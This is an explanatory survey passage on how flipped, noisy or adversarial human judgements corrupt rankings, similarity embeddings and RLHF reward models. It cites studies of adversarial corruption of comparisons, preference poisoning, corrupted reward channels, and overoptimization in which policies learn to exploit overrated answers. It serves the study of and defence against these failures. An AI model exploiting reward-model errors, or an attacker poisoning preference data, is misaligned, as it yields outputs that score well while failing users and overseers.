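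### How much corruption a ranking can survive

Ranking many items gives some protection against false comparisons that a single pair lacks, because the comparisons have to be consistent with each other. If answer 1 beats answer 3 and answer 3 beats answer 7, a false claim that answer 7 beats answer 1 contradicts the other two results. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) works out the exact limits of this protection under the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes an adversary who knows the true scores and all the honest data, and who can add, delete or alter the results for any pair.

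The most effective attack keeps the false data consistent. The adversary chooses a group of items and pretends that their scores are all higher by the same amount. Comparisons within the group and among the other items stay valid, so the adversary only has to alter comparisons between an item in the group and one outside it. Once it has altered them all, the data fit the false scores perfectly and contain no contradictions.

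In one example, Agarwal and colleagues give five items strengths of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21 (the exponentials of their scores, up to a common factor). Honest annotators compare seven of the ten possible pairs. The adversary alters three of those seven results, which makes the strengths appear to be 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. The first item, which is actually the weakest, now ranks second, and the second item ranks first.

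The general theorem is that, with unlimited answers per pair, the true scores can be recovered if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, more honest pairs than corrupted pairs connect the groups. In the bread project, where annotators compare all 45 pairs, nine pairs connect answer 5 to the rest, so Dev would have to control the results of five of them to make answer 5's score unrecoverable. A pair counts as corrupted if its reported win rate is false at all, so altering a few votes on every pair would corrupt all 45.

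If the project compares enough randomly chosen pairs, the rule reduces to a threshold of one quarter. The scores are recoverable when the adversary corrupts less than that share of each item's pairs, and may be unrecoverable above it. The threshold is a quarter because, when the items are divided into equal halves, about half of each item's pairs link it to an item in the other half, and the adversary needs to corrupt about half of those to make the scores unrecoverable.

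Few real projects have such regular data. Agarwal and colleagues found that two public datasets, one of comparisons between GIFs and one between YouTube videos, contain groups so weakly connected that corrupting a single pair breaks the majority rule. Chatbot preference data can be even more fragile. If a project collects two answers per prompt and one vote on them, it has no other comparison of the same two answers that could contradict a false vote. Any protection for the reward model has to come from similarities between prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

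Even when the true scores are recoverable, recovering them can be hard. The paper's efficient algorithm finds corrupted pairs by looking for inconsistent cycles. Its proof covers corruption of at most 0.8% of each item's pairs, even when annotators compare nearly every pair, though the algorithm tolerated much more in experiments. It recovers the true scores exactly with unlimited votes per pair and approximately with a finite number, and the guaranteed error shrinks as the votes increase. The theory also assumes that honest people share one set of scores, so an ordinary difference of taste could look like corruption. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, by Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, divides the voters rather than the pairs into honest and malicious, which is closer to a crowdsourcing site, where one person controls an account and everything it submits.

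### The cost of learning while the answers arrive

Some systems use earlier answers to choose the next comparison. For example, a website might show visitors two bread recipes at a time and gradually favour the popular ones. Researchers call this a dueling bandit problem and measure failure by regret, the total loss from showing options worse than the best one.

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) proved in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* that regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of flipped answers, whatever the algorithm. Their proof needs only two options. If people prefer the first with probability ½ + Δ, the adversary reverses enough of the first option's wins to make the probability look like ½ − Δ. For a 55–45 preference, this means reversing 10% of all answers, twice the share needed to overturn a simple majority, because the data must look exactly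 like honest answers from people with the opposite preference.

With 100 flips, the adversary can keep this up for about 1,000 comparisons. If regret grows by 0.05 each time the website shows the worse recipe, showing it in both positions throughout would produce a regret of 100. An algorithm that performs well on honest data will quickly settle on whichever recipe seems to be winning, so its regret here will be nearly that high. An algorithm that settles more slowly would have less regret under attack but more when the same answers were honest.

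Algorithms that aren't designed to handle corruption can do far worse than this minimum. Agarwal and colleagues show that several of them may keep choosing badly for the whole run even if the number of flips grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. Their own algorithm avoids this by never eliminating an option completely and by choosing comparisons partly at random. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of flips that involve the best option, and that number doesn't have to be known in advance.

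One might hope that human errors are easier to handle than an attack, since people get better with practice. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, tested this hope mathematically. In their model, a person misjudges how much better one option is than another, and the largest possible misjudgement at comparison t shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ − 1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. They proved that after T comparisons the regret can be at least of the order

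d · max(√T, T^ρ)

where d is the number of dimensions in which the options vary. At ρ = 0.75, a person's misjudgements shrink to a tenth of their original size over 10,000 comparisons. The error term T^ρ is nevertheless 1,000, ten times the √T that would remain without errors. The bound holds even if the learner knows ρ.

Cheng and colleagues say only that this suggests fading errors may be no easier to handle than arbitrary ones, because their setting differs from earlier work. They assume a continuous range of options and a smoothly curved utility function with one peak, and they allow errors to follow any pattern within the shrinking limit. In a real project, then, training annotators doesn't automatically make their early mistakes negligible. Misjudgements have to shrink at least as fast as 1/√t to stop affecting the rate at which regret grows.

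### What no amount of data can settle

All these guarantees assume a limit on the errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can achieve without one. Their agent observes a reward in each situation it reaches, but that reward may differ from the true one. If every true reward function and every pattern of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

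The proof uses the same kind of ambiguity as the one between flip rates above and below one half. For any true rewards and corruption, one can reverse the scale of the true rewards and adjust the corruption so that the agent observes exactly the same numbers. A policy that earns a lot of true reward in one case earns little in the other, so no policy can do well in both. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

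A limit on the number of errors isn't always enough either. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which only two situations have corrupted rewards and high true rewards are plentiful, yet an agent that tries to infer the true rewards still has nearly the worst possible average regret. With 100 situations open to corruption, its regret is 0.99 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent settles in the situation that looks best, which may be one of the corrupted ones. It can't detect the error from other situations, because each situation provides information only about its own reward.

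The problem becomes solvable when the agent can check the same reward with several sources. If at most k sources are corrupt, the majority of more than 2k sources must be right. One source known to be reliable is also enough. In the bread project, if only Dev might answer falsely about a pair, three annotators would be enough. If Ben, Cleo and Dev all favour the fluent wrong answer, the project would need seven people, with the other four all correct, or one baker whose judgement it has independent reason to trust. The theorem assumes that every uncorrupted source is exactly right, so random slips and differences of taste would raise the number of sources needed.

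## What do false answers do to a learned similarity model?

A false similarity answer makes a model move the less similar item closer to the reference and the more similar item further away. If false answers are random and each item appears in many questions, the correct answers undo most of this. In simulations, models have stayed useful with 10% to 20% of the answers flipped. The remaining error depends partly on how much weight the loss gives to an answer that contradicts the others.

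Most of the experiments use methods that learn from the answers alone, without pretrained features that could limit the effect of a false answer.

### One false answer among four photographs

Photographs 6 and 7 in the pet project show tabby cats, and photographs 8 and 9 show greyhounds. Suppose their correct positions on a line are 0, 1, 3 and 4. Researchers call such a set of positions an embedding. A program finds one by starting from arbitrary positions and shifting them in small steps until the distances match as many answers as possible.

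Four photographs allow 12 similarity questions, and these positions give the correct answer to all of them. Ben is asked whether photograph 6 or 9 looks more like photograph 7, and he clicks on 9 by mistake.

Stochastic triplet embedding (STE), a widely used method from 2012, turns distances into probabilities. Let a be the squared distance from the reference to the photograph that the annotator named, and b the squared distance to the other one. The probability of the recorded answer is

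e^(−a) / [e^(−a) + e^(−b)] = σ(b − a)

and the loss is minus its logarithm. For Ben's answer, a is 9 and b is 1, so the probability is about 0.03% and the loss is 8. A gradient step of size 0.1 on this answer alone moves photograph 7 from 1 to 1.8, photograph 9 from 4 to 3.4 and photograph 6 from 0 to −0.2. The two cats were 1 apart and are now 2 apart. Photograph 8 hasn't moved, but it is now only 1.2 from photograph 7, so the positions also give the wrong answer to a question that Ben never saw.

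The 11 correct answers only partly correct the photographs' positions. Two of them, like Ben's answer, use photograph 7 as the reference, and they put 6 closer than 8 and 8 closer than 9. Ben's answer puts 9 closer than 6, so no positions can satisfy all three. STE's total loss approaches its minimum as the three distances from photograph 7 become equal, and in two dimensions the photographs can be arranged this way while satisfying the other nine answers. Photograph 7 therefore ends up as far from the other cat as from either greyhound, and Ben's one mistake has cancelled two correct answers. If Ada, Cleo and Dev answer the same question correctly, the best fit has the right order again.

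### How strongly each method reacts

The four classic methods differ mainly in their loss. Generalized non-metric multidimensional scaling (GNMDS) uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + a − b). Crowd kernel learning (CKL) replaces STE's probability with (μ + b) / (2μ + a + b), where μ is a constant set by the user. The heavy-tailed version of STE, t-STE, uses a probability that falls more slowly as the distance grows. In its most heavy-tailed common setting, it gives the same probability as CKL with μ = 1.

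*Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking* (Amid, Vlassis and Warmuth, 2016) argues that none of these methods handles noise well, because a single badly violated triplet can have an unlimited loss and dominate the total. The paper's method, t-ETE, caps each triplet's loss. In its simplest setting, the loss is (1 + a) / (2 + a + b), which can't exceed 1.

The table shows how strongly each loss moves the photographs when an annotator wrongly names a distant one as similar. The similar photograph is always at distance 1 from the reference, and the wrongly named one is at distance 1, 3 or 10. Each figure is the slope of the loss with respect to a photograph's position.

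| Method | Pull on the named photograph, 1 away | 3 away | 10 away | Push on the similar photograph when the named one is 1 away | 10 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMDS | 2 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| STE | 1 | 6 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| CKL and t-STE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| t-ETE | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

With GNMDS and STE, the most obviously false answers have the strongest effect on the model. With CKL and t-STE, such an answer pulls the distant photograph closer less strongly, but it still pushes the similar photograph away, and that push nearly doubles between the first case and the last. With t-ETE, both the pull and the push shrink almost to zero.

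The program can't tell which answer is false from a ceiling on the loss. In the four-photograph example, a loss that only counted violated answers would have three equally good solutions, because giving up any one of the three answers breaks the circle. Only one of them puts the photographs in the right order. To choose among them, the program needs answers about other photographs or more votes on the same question.

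### Tests of robust embeddings

To test t-ETE, Amid and colleagues generated triplets from 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 800 photographs of scenes, with 100 triplets per image. They reversed a random share of the training triplets and measured how many held-out triplets the embedding satisfied. The accuracy of GNMDS, CKL, STE and t-STE began to fall with only a few false triplets, while t-ETE's accuracy hardly changed with up to 15% reversed. In a separate demonstration on 6,000 digits with 20% reversed, t-STE produced no meaningful arrangement, while t-ETE's arrangement was nearly the same as it was without the reversals.

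Amid and colleagues built their triplets in a way that favoured t-ETE. Each triplet contrasted one of an image's 20 nearest neighbours with an image much further away, so almost every reversal was a blatant error that the ceiling suppresses. When people confuse two nearly equal candidates, the loss is far below the ceiling, so t-ETE has little to suppress. Amid and colleagues also tested t-ETE on human judgements of the similarity of musicians, and its nearest-neighbour error was 0.52, against 0.63 for t-STE. This is some evidence that t-ETE helps with real answers, though nobody knows how many of those answers were false.

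*Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) compared many methods under two kinds of noise, one that flips each triplet with a fixed probability and one that adds random errors to the distances before comparing them. Every method got worse as the noise increased. At moderate to high levels, STE, t-STE and a version of CKL performed about equally well, and better than more elaborate methods based on neural networks. Reducing the influence of distant items, as t-STE does, therefore seems to give little protection against noise by itself.

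Ma and colleagues took another approach with robust ordinal embedding, which looks for false answers while it fits the positions. It gives every comparison an adjustment γ that can absorb a mismatch between the recorded answer and the distances. For a comparison with one vote, the method minimizes

½(y − s − γ)² + λ|γ|

where y is 1 for the recorded answer, s is b − a, and λ sets the price of an adjustment. If the mismatch y − s is smaller than λ, the cheapest choice is γ = 0. Above that, γ absorbs everything except λ. For Ben's answer, s is −8 and the mismatch is 9, so with λ = 0.5 the adjustment absorbs 8.5 and the answer acts on the positions as if the mismatch were 0.5. Large adjustments also mark answers that deserve a second look, which is the aim of the noise filters used in deep metric learning.

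For a simulation, Ma and colleagues placed 100 points in ten dimensions and drew 10,000 correct triplets for training. They copied each triplet 15 to 50 times to imitate votes, then reversed up to 25% of the comparisons. They also used a public collection of 9,107 human answers about 400 musicians, of which 5,000 served as training data. The figures are median error rates on test questions:

| Method | Simulation, no false answers | Simulation, 25% false | Musicians, none added | Musicians, 25% added |
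|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMDS | 24.3% | 24.9% | 25.1% | 24.6% |
| CKL | 19.8% | 16.3% | 23.6% | 21.2% |
| STE | 18.8% | 20.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Robust ordinal embedding | 9.6% | 10.3% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

In the simulation, robust ordinal embedding made about half as many errors as STE, even when there were no false answers. Ma and colleagues attribute this advantage to the way the method enforces the number of dimensions and uses all the votes on a comparison. False answers had little effect. They raised robust ordinal embedding's error by 0.7 percentage points and STE's by 1.6, and CKL's error fell.

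On the musician data, all four methods had lower error rates after the researchers added false answers, and robust ordinal embedding fell behind CKL and STE. Ma and colleagues say this is because the test answers also contain errors, which would count against a method that correctly rejects false answers. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why bad training data would improve the other methods. The simulation is evidence that robust ordinal embedding is accurate, but neither experiment is strong evidence that its accuracy comes from detecting false answers.

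### Classifying without an embedding

For projects that need categories rather than distances, *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (Perrot and von Luxburg, 2018) presents TripletBoost, which learns to classify items directly from triplets. It picks two reference items from different categories, such as a cat and a greyhound, and assumes that items judged closer to the cat are probably cats and those judged closer to the greyhound are probably greyhounds. This rule makes no prediction for an item if nobody has judged which of the two it is closer to.

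TripletBoost combines up to a million such rules by weighted vote. Apart from a small correction, a rule's weight is half the logarithm of the ratio of correctly to incorrectly classified examples. A rule that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 0.69, one that is right 60% of the time has 0.20, and one that does no better than chance has zero. A single flipped answer changes how one rule classifies one item, and rules that depend on many false answers lose influence.

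Perrot and von Luxburg tested TripletBoost on six datasets, generating triplets from known distances and swapping 0%, 10% or 20% of them at random. They describe it as quite resistant to this noise. It held up better than a method that sorts items with a tree of comparisons, where one early false answer can send an item down the wrong branch. TripletBoost did poorly on small datasets when only 1% of the possible triplets were available, because most of its rules then abstained on nearly every example. It assumes that answers are flipped uniformly and independently, as they were in these tests.

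### When hard questions cause most of the errors

STE's loss already allows errors to be more frequent on harder comparisons, because it assumes that the probability of a correct answer is a logistic function of the difference in squared distances. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) makes the same assumption.

Mundnich, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings*, compared difficulty-dependent errors with uniform ones. They took one frame per second from two videos that show only a shade of green with changing intensity, which gave 267 and 178 frames. The task was to recover each frame's intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1, from answers about which of two frames looked more like a third frame.

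In one set of simulations, each answer had about a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being false, regardless of how easy the question was. In the other set, the probability of a correct answer was σ(kΔ), where Δ is the difference in squared distances and k sets the annotator's precision. At k = 20, an annotator is right 55% of the time when Δ is 0.01 and 88% of the time when it is 0.1. At k = 2, an annotator answers even the easiest possible question falsely 12% of the time.

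STE was the best method overall under both kinds of error. Results generally got worse with more noise and better with more triplets, though GNMDS didn't always improve with more triplets. CKL and t-STE sometimes did better with more noise. Their losses have several local minima, and Mundnich and colleagues suspect that noise sometimes helped the program reach a better one.

They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk two cents per answer for the same task. Because they knew the true shades, they could count the false answers directly. The error rate was 12.2% for the longer video and 17.9% for the shorter one. Among the three most active annotators, errors became rarer as the difference grew, closely following the logistic curve with k = 20.

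The false answers did little harm. The intensities STE recovered correlated with the true ones at 0.975 for the longer video and 0.971 for the shorter. With half as many answers, the correlations were 0.973 and 0.969. The conditions were favourable because the embedding had only one dimension and the full datasets held about 176 answers per frame for the longer video and 78 for the shorter. A collection of photographs that differ in many ways would need far more answers to limit the effect of false ones equally well.

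The experiment also tested a simple estimate of the error rate, the share of answers that contradict the finished embedding. For the longer video this gave 16.1%, above the true 12.2%, and for the shorter one it gave 12.9%, below the true 17.9%. Without knowing the true shades, the researchers would have concluded that workers made mistakes more often on the longer video, when they made them less often.

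### False answers in robot learning

An error in a similarity model matters more if another system depends on the model. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses similarity answers to guide a search for solutions that are both good and different from each other. The search keeps an archive divided into cells, each for a different kind of solution, and stores the best solution found for each cell. Engineers usually have to define what counts as different, but here the program learns it from triplets with a hinge loss.

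One test used a simulated robot arm with ten joints. The goal was to reach as many points on a plane as possible while keeping the joint angles similar to one another. The researchers simulated people's answers to 1,000 similarity questions by comparing where the arm's tip ended up. They then flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the answers at random, regardless of how difficult each comparison was.

The score adds up the quality of the best solution in each cell, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ding and colleagues calculated it once over all the solutions the search found and once over only those left in the final archive. The second score depends more on whether the learned measure of difference matches the true one.

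| Similarity answers | Score, all solutions found | Score, final archive |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 0.9 |
| 5% flipped | 72.4 ± 0.8 | 55.6 ± 0.7 |
| 10% flipped | 68.3 ± 4.7 | 44.5 ± 11.5 |
| 20% flipped | 62.6 ± 5.1 | 35.4 ± 10.1 |
| No flips, all answers collected before the search | 54.5 ± 4.3 | 31.8 ± 4.5 |
| True tip positions, no learning | 74.8 ± 0.2 | 74.8 ± 0.2 |

Flipping 5% of the answers had almost no effect. Flipping 20% lowered the score for all solutions by 14% and the score for the archive by 37%. The search still found many good solutions, but the distorted measure often failed to separate them. Results also became less predictable. With 10% of answers flipped, the spread in the archive score was about twelve times as large as with none flipped.

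Ding and colleagues stress that their method with 20% of answers flipped still beat the version that collected all its answers in advance and had none flipped. In the archive, that lead is 3.6 points, well within the spread. Some of the loss from flips may come from having too little information. At a flip rate of 20%, 1,000 answers may carry as little information as 360 correct ones, according to the upper bound on the information lost to random flips, and the score in this task depended strongly on the number of answers. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether more answers would make up for the flips.

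In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted a robot arm to learn which features of a movement matter to people, such as the arm's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. They showed each participant three movements of a simulated arm and asked which two were most alike. The robot then used the learned features to predict which movements a person would prefer.

Ten people gave 100 similarity answers each. The features learned from these answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's features did, and they led to better predictions of people's preferences. They worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulations with perfect answers.

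Bobu and colleagues blame the interface for part of this gap. Some participants judged the same movements differently depending on the angle from which they saw the three-dimensional scene. Others found it hard to decide when one movement matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. The viewing angle caused errors, but a choice between height and distance may have no correct answer. The study shows that imperfect answers can still be useful, but it doesn't show how many errors the method tolerates, because Bobu and colleagues don't report how many answers were false. They noticed that some questions took people longer than others and suggest using response time to decide how far to trust an answer.

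### Wholly random and wholly inverted answers

Perrot and von Luxburg, Ma and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues never flipped more than a quarter of the answers, so their experiments don't show what would happen if all the answers were random or all were inverted. The geometry does allow some predictions for embeddings learned from scratch.

If every answer is a coin toss and each question has many answers, STE's loss is lowest when all distances are equal. More than three items can't all be equally far apart on a flat map, so STE would pull them towards a single point. With few answers per question, it would instead fit chance patterns in the answers and produce an arrangement that looks structured but doesn't reflect real similarity.

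Inverted answers can look consistent in a small collection. If annotators always named the less similar photograph, a model could satisfy all 12 answers about photographs 6 to 9 by placing them in a slightly uneven square, with the two cats at opposite corners and the greyhounds at the other two.

This stops working as the collection grows. With m cats and m greyhounds, the average squared distance between a cat and a greyhound must be at least 1 − 1/m times the average squared distance between two animals of the same kind. With two of each, the average for unlike animals can be as low as half the average for like ones, but with 50 of each, it must be at least 98% of it. In a few dimensions, the model would therefore fail to fit many inverted answers. A researcher could notice the poor fit, but would get no such warning from wholly inverted preferences.

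## What do noisy preferences do to reward models and the policies trained on them?

False similarity judgements affect only the similarity model, but false preferences can affect both the reward model and the policy, because developers use the reward model to train the policy to write answers that score highly. Randomly flipped preferences often lower a reward model's accuracy by only a few percentage points. But if they leave one kind of bad answer with a high score, the policy may learn to write mostly that kind.

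### How a flip reaches the policy

Random flips mainly shrink the gaps between scores when every kind of answer appears in many comparisons. This alone does little harm to a policy. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they still keep the same answer, because the order hasn't changed. In reinforcement learning, halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling β, the weight of the KL penalty, so the policy still moves in the right direction but stays closer to the reference.

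Flipped labels do more harm when a kind of answer is rare in the data. Suppose 1,000 unusual faults, such as an invented citation, each appear in three comparisons, and honest annotators would always reject the faulty answer. If 20% of the comparisons flip at random, at least two of the three will favour the faulty answer for about 104 of the faults. A reward model with no other evidence will learn to reward those faults. Its accuracy on a test set will hardly change, because each fault is rare. But policy training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, so these faults can become common in the policy's answers.

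Two hypothetical reward models for the ten bread answers show why average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the policy will perform. The first always ranks the five best answers above the five worst, but orders the answers within each half at random. It gets all 25 pairs across the halves right and about half of the other 20, so its accuracy is about 78%. The second orders nine answers perfectly but puts the worst answer on top. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, or 80%. A program that returns the highest-scoring answer will return one of the five best answers with the first model, but the worst answer with the second.

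The harm also depends on how extensively the program searches for high-scoring answers. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n to measure how far this moves the output from the original policy. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad, but the reward model scores them above all the others, which it ranks correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one good and one overrated answer, so the reward model is about 98% accurate on random pairs.

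| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Chance of returning an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | Over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If the overrated answers score one point higher than all the others, they make up 7% of the best policy's output when β is 0.5, 60% when β is 0.2, and over 99% when β is 0.1.

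In overoptimization, the reward model's scores keep rising, while the true quality of the answers rises for a while and then falls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes how label errors contribute to this. The reward model memorizes wrong labels, and policy training then amplifies the errors. The size of the effect is hard to calculate from the reward model alone. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that it may also depend on the training algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

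More accurate reward models tend to produce better policies. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained policies against four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On harmlessness, the policies ranked in the same order as their reward models did on accuracy. On helpfulness, the most accurate reward model was right on 79.5% of comparisons and the second most accurate on 71.4%, but the second model's policy scored higher, at −7.2 against −7.5. The reward models came from different projects, so accuracy wasn't the only difference between them.

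### Early tests with simulated teachers

The B-Pref benchmark of 2021 tested the whole process on simulated robots. Lee and colleagues used two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. A simulated teacher compared short clips of the robot's behaviour, a reward model learned from the answers, and the robot trained on the learned reward. This cycle repeated with new clips. The researchers ran each test ten times and compared the results with those of a robot trained on the true reward.

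The algorithms PEBBLE and PrefPPO both learned fairly efficiently from teachers who never gave a wrong label. They often did poorly with a teacher who flipped 10% of the answers and with one who chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be less certain of every label, didn't help. On the harder walking task, a teacher who declared ties between similar clips was more useful than one who always named the better clip.

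In this cycle, a false answer also affects which questions come later. If the learned reward overrates a strange gait, the robot will walk that way more often, and the teacher will see more clips of it. Correct answers about those clips can then fix the reward. If the reward model is fixed during policy training, its errors can't be corrected this way.

B-Pref can't show whether random or difficulty-dependent errors do more harm, because its two imperfect simulated teachers may flip different shares of their answers overall. Asking more informative questions can also raise the flip rate of the teacher who follows Bradley–Terry probabilities. In one experiment limited to 2,000 questions, choosing clips on which the reward model was uncertain led to better walking, even though more of those questions ended in ties, where a teacher who had to choose a winner would often be guessing. Later work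 on robust methods, including *RIME* (2024), adopted the same simulated teachers.

### Different errors at the same flip rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made this comparison on language models, matching the flip rates, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to train a policy, T5-Large (770 million parameters), to summarize Reddit posts and, separately, to give helpful replies. They treated the scores of a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters as the truth. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labelled with the gold model. They then introduced errors into the labels at rates from 5% to 50%.

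Three methods produced the errors. The first flipped labels at random. The second drew each label from Bradley–Terry probabilities, after dividing the gap between the two scores by a constant that set the overall flip rate. The third added random errors to the two scores before comparing them, to imitate labels from an imperfect reward model. The second and third methods were more likely to flip a label when the two scores were close.

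The researchers measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's. Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained policy still won more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are random, it won less than half the time, so training made the model worse.

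The loss accelerates as more labels are flipped, which fits the theory of random flips. The signal left in the labels is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Raising ε from 0 to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, and raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that remains.

At equal flip rates, the three kinds of error did about the same harm. Gao and colleagues repeated each experiment five to ten times and found no significant differences between them, though this doesn't rule out small ones. The result is surprising because the Bradley–Terry model assumes errors of the second kind, and because a flip between two nearly equal answers should do little harm. One possible reason is that the win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a terrible one as the same loss. Another is that difficulty-dependent errors fall mainly on close pairs, and a policy that already avoids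 terrible answers can improve only by learning these finer distinctions. Suppose half of the pairs are easy and never flip, and the other half are close and flip 40% of the time. The average flip rate is 20%, but each judgement of a close pair carries only 4% as much information as an error-free one, compared with 36% if every pair flipped 20% of the time.

Some kinds of error were easier to remove than others. The researchers kept only pairs with a large gap between their gold scores. A threshold of 80% confidence, or a gap of about 1.4, discarded more than half of the data but still improved the policy when errors were more likely on close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which are just as common among pairs with a large gap. A real project has no gold scores, so it would have to estimate the gaps with a less reliable model. Increasing β didn't help in general and sometimes made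 the results worse.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports that when the chance of a flip varies between examples, the performance of DPO and a related method, SimPO, falls rapidly as the flip rate rises. If such flips consistently favour a feature such as length, they can teach the policy a bias towards it, though flips on close calls don't necessarily have this effect.

### Searching with a noisy reward model

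Coste and colleagues studied overoptimization with reward models trained on flipped labels. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers that a policy with 1.4 billion parameters gave to 46,000 instructions. They trained smaller reward models for five passes on these labels, either as they were or with 25% of them flipped. They then optimized the policy against the reward models with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 12,500.

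They compared single reward models with ensembles of five. An ensemble can combine its members' scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = average − λ · variance

For example, suppose all five members give answer 1, which is correct, a score of 1.5. One member gives answer 2, which is fluent but wrong, a score of 6, and the other four give it 1. The average for answer 2 is 2, so averaging ranks it above answer 1. Its lowest score is 1, and its penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 0, so both cautious methods rank answer 1 higher.

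In best-of-n sampling with a reward model of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single model by about 30% without flipped labels and by up to about 75% with them. These percentages depend on which gold score counts as zero, so they don't measure the harm done by the flipped labels. Comparing the ensemble methods with each other is more informative, because with 25% of labels flipped, averaging led to overoptimization and the two cautious methods didn't.

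The flips also made the ensemble's members disagree more from the start. During PPO with averaging, their disagreement grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests the policy was moving towards answers that only some members overrated. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

A KL penalty could also stop overoptimization. With a single reward model and 25% of the preference labels flipped, this took a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality. The cautious ensembles needed a weight of only 0.01 and lost almost no quality. A strong penalty holds the policy back from true improvements as well as false ones, which may explain why a larger weight didn't help in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

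All five members of an ensemble learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the part that outputs the score. They can therefore disagree about answers that the data leave uncertain, but they tend to share a mistake that the data support. If most annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, all five members will probably overrate answer 2, and neither cautious method will reject it.

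### Newer tests on larger models

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of flipped preference labels on two versions of Google's Gemma, each with about 2 billion parameters. They trained reward models for two passes on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a public collection. The figures are the accuracy of their baseline, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on RewardBench, a separate set of tests.

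| Model and number of comparisons | Unified-Feedback, none added | Unified-Feedback, 25% flipped | RewardBench, none added | RewardBench, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Gemma, 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| First Gemma, 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Second Gemma, 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Second Gemma, 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

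On Unified-Feedback, reversing a quarter of the labels lowered scores by only two to three points. More data made up for the flips roughly as theory predicts. At a flip rate of 25%, a learner needs two to four times as much data, so 400,000 comparisons should train a model about as well as 100,000 to 200,000 without added flips. The models trained on 400,000 comparisons with a quarter flipped did at least as well as those trained on 40,000 without added flips, but worse than those trained on 400,000 without them.

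Accuracy in some categories changed much more than the averages. For the second Gemma with 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 75.0% to 53.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. The model's scores would give a policy almost no guidance on reasoning problems. In one category, difficult chat questions, flips raised the first Gemma's accuracy from 37.3% to 43.9%. It had been choosing the wrong answer more often than not, and the flips moved it closer to guessing.

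The method that Duan and colleagues propose, Bayesian non-negative reward modeling, changes how the model computes a score. An ordinary reward model adds up many features of an answer, with positive and negative weights. The new model describes an answer by a list θ of factors that can't be negative, and gives each factor a weight Φ that can't be negative either:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Training pushes many of the factors and weights towards zero, so that each score depends on only a few of them. It also treats them as uncertain, drawing their values from learned distributions. This is meant to drop factors, such as length, that predict preferences only by coincidence. On a test where the rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for the baseline and 0.123 for the new model.

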